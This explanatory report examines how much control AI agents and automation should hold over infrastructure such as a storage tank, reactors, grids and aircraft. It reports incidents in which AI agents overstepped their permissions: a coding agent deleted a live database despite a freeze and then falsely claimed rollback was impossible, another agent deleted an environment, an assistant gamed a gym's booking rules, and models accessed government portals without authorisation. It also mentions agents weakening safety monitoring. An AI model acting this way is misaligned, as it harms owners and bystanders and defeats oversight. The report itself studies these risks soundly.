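### Decisions that automatic systems make

Safety engineers have also taken some decisions away from operators on purpose. American design rules require a reactor's protection system to start by itself when conditions threaten the fuel. The standard for such systems, IEEE 603 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires that a protective action continue to completion once a machine or a person has started it. An operator must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. Without this requirement, a signal that flickered for a second could leave a safety valve half open, or a startled operator could cancel the response by reflex.

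IEEE 603 also requires that operators be able to start the protective actions manually from the control room. They can thus add protection with a simple action, but can remove it only deliberately and once the protective actions are complete. A similar arrangement would suit an AI agent. A plant could let the agent trigger the tank's trip but give it no way to reset or bypass the trip, because a false reset could cause a spill, while a false trip would only lose a delivery.

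US regulations have long incorporated the 1991 edition of the standard. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the most recent edition, from 2018. At the start of September 2026, the NRC expected to publish the final rule on 30 October, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

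Automatic protection on electricity grids acts even faster. North American networks run at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If it drops too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers within a fraction of a second, because power stations may otherwise shut down to prevent damage and black out a much larger area. No operator approves the disconnection. People gave up that decision when they set the limits years earlier, choosing which customers would lose power and at what frequency.

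Reactor designers divide control between machines and people partly by time. INSAG-10 leaves the first phase of an accident to automatic systems, and many countries specify how long that phase lasts. American designers have traditionally assumed that operators do nothing useful for the first 10 minutes, and British and German designers assume about 30. The designer must show that the plant stays safe for that long with no human help. Some recent designs allow much more time. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor needs no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents it was designed to withstand.

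This convention governs what designers may count on. Operators may still act in the first ten minutes, and their actions can help or do harm.

### How much time does the operator have?

Time also matters in simpler plants. Process safety time is the time between a dangerous deviation and the accident it causes if nobody acts. An operator's response counts as protection only if the operator can complete it within that time and leave enough for the equipment to react.

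For the tank, the calculation needs only the floor area A, the height h between two levels, and the net inflow Q, which is what flows in minus what flows out:

time = A × h ÷ Q

The tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, so each metre of height holds 50 cubic metres. At a net inflow of 2.5 cubic metres a minute, the liquid takes 50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 minutes to rise from the alarm at 8 metres to the trip at 9, and another 20 minutes to reach the rim.

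Suppose an agent tries to finish a delivery early by opening the inlet valve fully and starting the spare pumps. This raises the net inflow to 15 cubic metres a minute, so the time between alarm and trip falls to 50 ÷ 15 minutes, or 3 minutes 20 seconds.

| Net inflow (m³ a minute) | Alarm to trip | Alarm to overflow if the trip fails | Alarm to trip if the agent has also raised the alarm to 8.9 metres |
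|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 20 min | 40 min | 2 min |
| 5 | 10 min | 20 min | 1 min |
| 15 | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 40 s | 20 s |

Suppose the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to work out what is wrong and two to stop the flow. These eight minutes fit easily into 20. At the higher inflow, the liquid reaches the trip long before the operator has finished. If the trip fails, the tank overflows more than a minute before the operator can stop the pumps.

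The alarm still sounds at the right level and the operator still has the legal right to intervene, but the agent's action has removed the operator's chance to respond. In the earlier risk calculation, this has the same effect as suppressing the alarm, provided every controller failure happens at the higher inflow.

A plant can prevent this by working backwards from the time its operators need. To guarantee them ten minutes between alarm and trip, the plant must cap the net inflow at 50 ÷ 10 = 5 cubic metres a minute, even if the pumps could deliver three times as much. The agent must not be able to change that limit. Alternatively, the plant could accept the faster filling, stop counting the operator as a layer of protection, and add another automatic device. An agent could also slow the pumps as the level approached 8 metres. If the net inflow fell to 1 cubic metre a minute, the operator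 would have 50 minutes.

### Three Mile Island

More time and more authority help only if the operator makes the right choice. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

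About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and believed the reactor had too much water. They had learned in training to avoid overfilling it. Within minutes they shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

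At Three Mile Island, a single false belief led trained operators to disable working protection, which is the best argument against treating a human override as safe by definition. In April 1979 the NRC told plants with similar reactors that operators should not override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe. INSAG-10, a report by the IAEA's advisers, classes such mistaken overrides as errors of commission, meaning wrong actions rather than missed steps, and warns that they can trigger common-cause failures.

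The commission put much of the blame on poor training, confusing procedures and the industry's failure to pass on a warning from an earlier incident with the same kind of valve. It did not conclude that operators should lose the power to override. INSAG-10 likewise describes a mixed record, in which operators' initiatives have also helped in situations the procedures did not clearly cover. In March 2011 the tsunami disabled much of the cooling at Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. About 200 workers prevented a meltdown by laying some nine kilometres of temporary cable by hand to restore the cooling, a repair that no protection system could have made.

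### Überlingen

People can also disagree about who or what has the final decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course above the German town of Überlingen. The only controller working the sector, in Zurich, was handling two workstations while technicians serviced the radar and telephone systems. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend.

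Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft issued their own instructions. These systems communicate with each other to coordinate opposite manoeuvres, in this case a climb for the Russian jet and a descent for the cargo plane. The cargo crew descended as instructed, but the Russian crew followed the controller and descended too. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the automatic instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

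The controller could direct traffic, and both captains had the final say over their own aircraft. The collision-avoidance system could only advise. German investigators found that the international rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Russian crew's manuals gave conflicting guidance. The controller could not see the system's advice to the pilots.

The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the automatic instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The machine's advice therefore takes priority over the controller's command, but the pilot, who still moves the controls in most aircraft, can refuse it. This priority makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, and coordination fails if only one crew complies. The rule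 also shows that "a human decides" is too vague a safety rule when several humans and machines can give instructions at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of giving a machine too much authority and too little protection against error. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the airflow became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

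The captains formally had final authority under international aviation rules. They could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released it. They could also cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Overriding MCAS therefore depended on a crew working out the problem while several warnings sounded at once, and Boeing had left the description of MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

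Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In effect, the company had counted pilots as a layer of protection without giving them enough time or information to do the job. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push the nose down so hard that pilots are unable to counter it by pulling back on the control column.

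*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, cites the crashes as an example of trusting technology without taking humans into account. It argues that some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. Experiments on how well people monitor automation support part of this concern.

### The F-16

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter has even greater powers and a much better record. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then gives control back.

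In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground at high speed. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to pull up, but the automatic recovery system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before the student did. If the system had needed the student's approval, it would have been useless, because the student could not act. The Air Force began fitting the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

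Its developers required first that the system do no harm, second that it not get in the pilot's way, and only third that it prevent collisions. They made it wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. A pilot can override it during a recovery. People kept the power to set limits and to override the system, and gave up only the power to approve a recovery before it starts, because there is no time to do so.

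### What automation needs before it can act alone

The F-16's system, the reactor trip and the grid's frequency relays each do one narrow thing in response to a few measurements. Engineers can analyse their behaviour in advance, including how they will respond to a false reading, and records of tests or service support their claimed reliability. MCAS also had a narrow function and fixed logic, so these two properties are not enough. It was unreliable, because one bad sensor could set it off, and its false actions were dangerous in themselves. A false reactor trip usually causes only lost production and some wear on the equipment.

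Bye applies similar tests to AI, using a chemical tank as an example. At a 2024 NRC conference, engineers presented a machine-learning controller that regulated the tank's level, which a conventional controller could not do. It worked perfectly once trained. Bye argues that a nuclear plant might trust such a controller if its inputs and outputs were limited, so that engineers could test it for exactly its intended use, and if separate safety systems dealt with its failures. The safety case could then rest on those systems rather than on the AI.

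Bye treats large language models differently because their answers are less repeatable and sometimes invented. A model that is right 94% of the time may be good enough for other work, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

Testing alone can hardly prove such a low failure probability. If a device fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3 ÷ p tests, so engineers need about that many tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than p. That means about 300 tests for the tank's trip, with a failure probability of 0.01, and about three million for a failure probability of one in a million. The tests must also resemble the device's real operating conditions. Engineers can supplement tests of a simple trip with data on its parts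 and an analysis of its logic. They have no comparable analysis for a language model that can choose among many tools, and a new version of the model would need fresh evidence.

*Human Authority* argues that people should keep the final decision in nuclear plants even where AI is more accurate on routine tasks, because an undetected AI error in a rare case could be severe. Three Mile Island weakens this argument, because in that rare case the automatic system was right and the people were wrong. But the emergency pumps that the operators cut back were simple equipment with a defined job, so their success is poor evidence for trusting a general-purpose agent. An agent that can only vary the tank's inflow below 5 cubic metres a minute might build up a comparable record. Deciding when to bypass the trip is a much broader task, because it depends on the state of the sensor, the reason for the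 test, the delivery schedule and everything else that might go wrong in the next hour.

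## How much authority do AI agents hold in infrastructure, and what has gone wrong?

Plants do not appear to let AI agents decide when to bypass a trip or make any comparable decision. Agents built on language models mostly read data and advise people. Most AI systems that control physical equipment by themselves are narrower models, each trained for one job. The table places documented examples on the five-step scale of authority, which runs from read-only access to acting without limits.

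| Sector | Example | Kind of AI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids | Reviewing requests for planned outages | Agents built on language models | 2: advise |
| Nuclear plants | Searching plant documents | Language model | 1: read only |
| Water supply | Setting a waterworks' output from forecast demand | Forecasting software | 4: act within limits |
| Data centres | Running the cooling system | Narrow trained model | 4: act within limits |
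| Chemical plants | Adjusting valves on a distillation column | Narrow trained model | 4: act within limits |
| Offices | Choosing heating and cooling settings in a trial | Language model | 4, with weak limits |
| Cloud computing | Repairing faults on a test network | Agents built on language models | 4: act within limits |

### Electricity grids

The most detailed public example comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power stations and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service, and CAISO's staff check that the grid can manage without it. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports more than 500 requests a day for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which worked with CAISO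 to build its agents, so this is a vendor's account. The system is now in daily use, and the American Public Power Association described an earlier pilot of it.

One agent analyses the next day's requests overnight and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and warns of new concerns. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and still make the final decision.

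Staff spend about 40 hours a day on some 700 requests, or roughly three and a half minutes on each. The agents process more than 500 in under eight minutes, which is less than a second each. Khuhro gives no figure for how many problems the agents miss. Speakers at the conference panel that the article describes responded to this worry by suggesting that AI results be compared with those of older methods and that people stay in the loop as a second line of defence. But if reviewers look closely only at the requests the agents flag, they will miss the same problems as the agents, and the two checks will no longer be independent.

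Other named projects also only advise operators or have little to do with live control. Argonne National Laboratory calls its research system, GridMind, a co-pilot for grid operators. The product described in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) runs a control room's analysis tools and briefs the operator on the results. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections (Walton, *Machine Learning Curves*, 2026). The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has a forecasting partnership with Google (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). New York's utilities use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026).

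There are signs that AI is moving towards control of infrastructure. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) describes early adopters who already use AI controllers, and others who are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. This claim is hard to check because Lee names no companies, and Lee has an interest in it as the head of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems. It is still plausible, because trading software already determines when some large grid batteries charge and discharge.

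Nobody has a full account of the authority AI agents hold in infrastructure, and the utilities themselves may not know. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. In September 2026, New York's regulators decided to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the utilities' growing use of AI.

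### Nuclear plants and waterworks

Nuclear operators work under the strictest rules about who may use the controls, and the AI they have announced has no role in operating them. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for example, uses a language-model system to search its huge collection of technical documents. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026) describes the industry's results with AI as mixed, even though it is a sponsored article and such articles usually play up success.

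Some Dutch waterworks have for years used software that forecasts water demand and sets the plant's output to match. The software acts without human approval, but it performs only one task and uses few inputs. Public examples of language-model agents controlling water treatment are hard to find.

### Cooling systems and distillation columns

Data-centre cooling shows how an AI system can move up the scale of authority. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and human operators applied them. The operators found this laborious, and by 2018 Google was letting the system apply the settings itself.

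Every five minutes, Google's data centre AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. The design closely matches bounded execution, and the local check didn't depend on the AI being right.

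In an example closer to the storage tank, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. The system, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), adjusted valves to keep a liquid level and the product's quality steady. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023.

Both systems predate today's agents and are much simpler. Neither could search for a password, write a program or decide that its task required changing another system. Their record is good evidence for giving narrow controllers bounded authority, but we can infer little from it about general-purpose agents.

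### Language models in buildings

Buildings are a natural place to try language models as controllers, because a bad decision usually makes people uncomfortable rather than hurting them. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2023 and March 2026, of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It rates none of the systems ready for industry to adopt now, three as close, and the other 63 as suitable only for research.

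The reviewers also sorted the studies by who is responsible for what happens to the equipment. At the two lower levels, the model makes recommendations or drafts, and a person decides. At the third, the model issues commands by itself where little is at stake, such as when setting a room's temperature. At the fourth, it does so where safety is at stake, such as in emergency ventilation or an emergency boiler shutdown. Four studies reached the third level and none reached the fourth.

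Few of the studies involved real equipment. Of the 15 about control, 12 took place entirely in simulation. The main exception is a trial in a working office, which ran for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. A language model received heat maps of the office, sensor readings and the occupants' comments, and chose the heating and cooling settings. The office used 47.9% less energy when the model controlled them.

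The saving is striking, but a trial this short can establish very little about safety. The rule for failure-free tests also applies to running time, so T years without a dangerous failure are still consistent with a rate of up to 3 ÷ T such failures a year. For a faultless seven and a half weeks, or 0.144 years, that means up to about 21 dangerous failures a year. Showing that an agent was as reliable as the tank's old controller, which failed once in ten years, would take 30 years without a failure, or one failure-free year at 30 similar tanks.

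The reviewers urge caution partly for technical reasons. Agents in the studies took seconds or minutes to respond, whereas some control loops in buildings need a decision within about a second. Repeated runs sometimes produced different recommendations. In one study, further training raised a model's accuracy at diagnosing faults from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but its explanations of cause and effect could still be unreliable. The model also needed retraining for other types of equipment.

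Neubauer and colleagues also found that the control prototypes had no formal layer between the model's output and the equipment. This puts them nearer the fifth step of the scale than their low stakes suggest. The occupants are protected mainly because a thermostat setting can't do much harm, and the same arrangement on a boiler would lack that protection.

The review covers published research, which the reviewers acknowledge lags behind practice. It would not include, for example, a company that recently connected an agent to its own boilers.

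### Telecoms and cloud computing

Agents come closer to direct control in cloud computing, where software can change nearly everything. Wu and colleagues' review includes ARM, a system with bounded authority that chooses repairs and carries them out through an interface offering only certain operations. The owner can require human approval for any operation. After a repair, ARM checks whether the service has recovered. Its developers tested it on a controlled network. Most of the reviewed systems in live use only diagnose problems or support people's decisions.

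Another system, AIM, writes repair plans for people to approve. In tests, its plans completed 71.9% of their tasks but fixed the fault only 25% of the time. An agent at the tank could fail in the same way if it closed the inlet valve as intended but liquid kept entering through another pipe. In both cases, someone who saw only a log of successful commands could wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

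Few of the studies tested what an attacker could achieve by feeding the model false readings or hidden instructions. This is a serious omission for systems that act on whatever the monitoring data shows.

Telecoms companies have let conventional algorithms adjust some radio settings in mobile networks for more than a decade. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in telecoms networks and cloud services. Agents could do the most damage when they change configurations or run in a closed loop, which means that they act, observe the result and act again without a person. The survey found much less complete evidence for these agents than for agents that read data and diagnose faults, for which the evidence was fairly strong.

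### A deleted database

Software developers have been quicker than plant operators to give agents write access, and the best-known accidents have happened in software development. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

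The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the database enforced it. The agent had the same powers over the live data that it would have needed on a test copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The stored copies of the data limited the damage, but Lemkin would not have used them had he believed the agent's false report. The agent that caused the loss also misinformed the person who could repair it, much as an agent at the tank might open the valve and then report that the alarm was faulty.

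### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending failed for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the system's environment.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's emphasis. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. By default, Kiro asks for permission before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The outage did not affect the company's main computing and storage services. Amazon afterwards required a second person's review for access to live systems.

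The two accounts largely agree on which layer of defence was missing. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, and nobody else had to approve the change before it took effect. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix a minor fault, and the company had in effect been relying on that hesitation as a safeguard.

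AI agents can also contribute to incidents by giving bad advice. Amazon said that in another incident, at its retail business, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The agent had changed nothing itself, so removing its write access would not have prevented the incident.

### A gym's waiting list

A much smaller incident occurred in an Australian gym's booking system in August 2026. A customer's AI assistant made unapproved changes in the system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it.

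The agency treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. Two layers of defence were missing. The assistant did not have to ask before changing someone else's booking, and the gym's system accepted changes that its own rules should have blocked. The harm was small because the stakes were low; no safeguard seems to have intervened.

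The person who lost out had no dealings with the agent and could not have refused its action. Similarly, on a shared industrial site, one company's agent might speed up its own delivery by moving another company's tanker down the queue, or by using cooling water that a neighbouring unit needed.

### A government portal

In the most serious case, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June 2026 during internal training and evaluation (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). One model got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister said it was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI later named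 four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026).

The public reports describe the agent reading files but not altering them. Reading is the lowest level on the scale of authority, but nobody had given the agent permission to do it.

OpenAI's training environment let the models reach outside systems, and the portal then let one of them in. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breaches only in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to further delays within the government. By this timeline, no alarm at OpenAI or in the government brought a prompt response, and the damage seems to have stayed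 small mainly because of what the portal held. In October an OpenAI executive appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

A system's owner normally grants an agent its execution authority. The Medicare and gym cases show that an agent can also find a weakness and gain powers the owner never meant to give it. A plant that chooses not to use agents may therefore still have to defend itself against other people's agents.

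### From computers to physical plants

All these incidents happened in IT systems, and none damaged physical equipment. They are better evidence about how agents use their permissions than about how often a plant would have an accident.

The mistakes about permissions apply most directly to plants. Replit's code freeze was a written instruction that no technical control enforced. A supervisor who told an agent not to change the tank's trip during a sensor test would also be relying on an instruction alone if the agent's account could still change it. Borrowed permissions are also a danger in plants where control and protection share an engineering computer. OpenAI has also reported agents that weakened its safety monitoring, which would be like silencing the tank's alarm.

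Recovery is harder in a plant than in software. Lemkin got the database back because a computer can keep an exact copy of data, but nobody can undo a spill, a ruptured pipe or a night without electricity at a hospital. The usual defence in software is to let the agent act and then reverse any mistakes. In a plant, that works for moving a valve by a few per cent, but not once liquid has left the tank.

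Physical plants also have advantages. The tank's wall, a mechanical float switch and a spring-loaded relief valve do not respond to software commands. Replit's database had no comparable protection, so one command was enough to delete its data. The tank also fills slowly enough to give people minutes to react, whereas a deletion can be over in seconds. An electricity grid allows less time because it can fail about as fast as a computer system.

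Some people in industry have also counted on the obscurity of their equipment, since each plant has its own mix of devices that few outsiders understand. That assumption looks much weaker now that agents have operated unfamiliar industrial equipment in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many commands agents carried out without trouble over the same period, and companies have little reason to announce small accidents. The lack of reported accidents in physical plants is also weak evidence of safety, because so few agents have control there. Lee argues that many industrial companies already can't establish what happened after a malfunction or a cyberattack, because they collect too little data from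 their control systems. At such a plant, an overflow caused by an agent might be recorded as a stuck valve.

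## Can operators exercise the authority they are given?

Operators can have full legal authority over an agent and still have little influence on what it does. They may not have time to read a request before they approve it, they may see only the readings the agent selected, or they may have forgotten how to run the process without it. Critics of human approval as a safeguard argue that people who supervise automation are usually in this position. If they are right, counting the operator as a layer of protection against a plant's own agent greatly overstates how well the plant is protected.

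### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of this objection comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, mainly about process plants. Bainbridge wrote that designers see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but that designers' own mistakes become a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they couldn't automate. These are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

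Taking over a process requires skill. Experienced operators move it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

Operators need to know how the plant behaves, and people keep that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, which isn't possible for someone who has to take over within seconds.

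Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log of readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

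Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the storage tank springs a small leak, the level controller opens the inlet valve slightly further to keep the level constant. The operator sees a steady reading until the valve can no longer make up for the leak.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible. The operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, yet the company automated the decision because it thought human judgement was inadequate for it.

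All of this applied to computers with fixed rules, which operators could at least study. An AI agent is harder to check because it may reach the same goal in a different way each time. Unlike the controllers of 1983, it can explain itself in words, but the explanation may be false, as Replit's user found.

Bainbridge concluded that a plant should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap, not that plants should automate less. Failures that develop within seconds also need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The argument counts against designs that depend on a person to take over at short notice when the automation fails, and much less against the tank's trip.

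### Complacency and automation bias

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided what they called the first empirical evidence of one of these effects. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

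After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The last result suggests giving the person who supervises an agent no other duties, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. Bainbridge thought that was about as long as anyone could stay attentive, and a control-room shift lasts eight or twelve hours. Companies also tend to buy agents to save labour, so supervising one is likely to be an extra duty for someone who is already busy. Making the automation fail more often would keep people alert, but Bainbridge had already warned that operators would then stop trusting it.

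A related problem is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half also had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses but was occasionally wrong. When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, the students with the aid followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

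Students are not trained operators, but training may not solve the problem. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice or instructions did not eliminate either.

These results suggest that independent displays, one of the standard remedies, may not be enough on their own. The students in the 1999 experiment had independent gauges, and many still followed the aid. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion that plants wire the most important readings directly to the operator's panel and use software displays only for detail. Three Mile Island, where a light misled the operators about the relief valve, is a good argument for this, and the NRC afterwards required plants to indicate the valve's position directly.

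An independent display is therefore necessary, but operators also have to look at it. To encourage this, the control room could withhold the agent's recommendation until the operator has read the tank's level and decided what to do. That takes time and may cancel much of the benefit of having the agent. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

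### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for each action creates a different burden. People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem software developers call approval fatigue. The best current figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%.

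A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of requests. The comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they show people considering what they are asked to approve.

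Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point told the agent to stop asking about commands or bypassed the permission system, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. This is much like an operator silencing a nuisance alarm.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

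By the same counts, the testers would have added little as a second layer behind the automatic check. They refused six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, or about 5%, so their probability of failure on demand would have been about 0.95. They refused a larger share, about 15%, of the commands the check blocked, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same dangerous commands.

Anthropic published these results to support a product change that made the automatic check the default. The testers had no stake in the code, so an operator who knows the tank and would be held responsible for a spill should do better, though the experiment didn't measure how much better. The results suggest that tiredness is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

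Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

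Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a plant's controls are at least as sensitive. In its earlier article, Anthropic wrote that the automatic check should not replace *careful* human review. The evidence suggests that people don't review carefully by default, so a plant has to arrange for them to do so.

### Two hundred requests a shift

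Suppose an agent at the tank makes 200 requests in a 12-hour shift, or one every 3.6 minutes, and 1% are dangerous. If the reviewer catches 70% of those, 200 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.6 dangerous actions get through per shift. With two shifts a day, that is about 440 a year, whereas the tank's old controller failed only once in ten years. Not all of these actions would cause an overflow, because the alarm, the trip and the wall remain.

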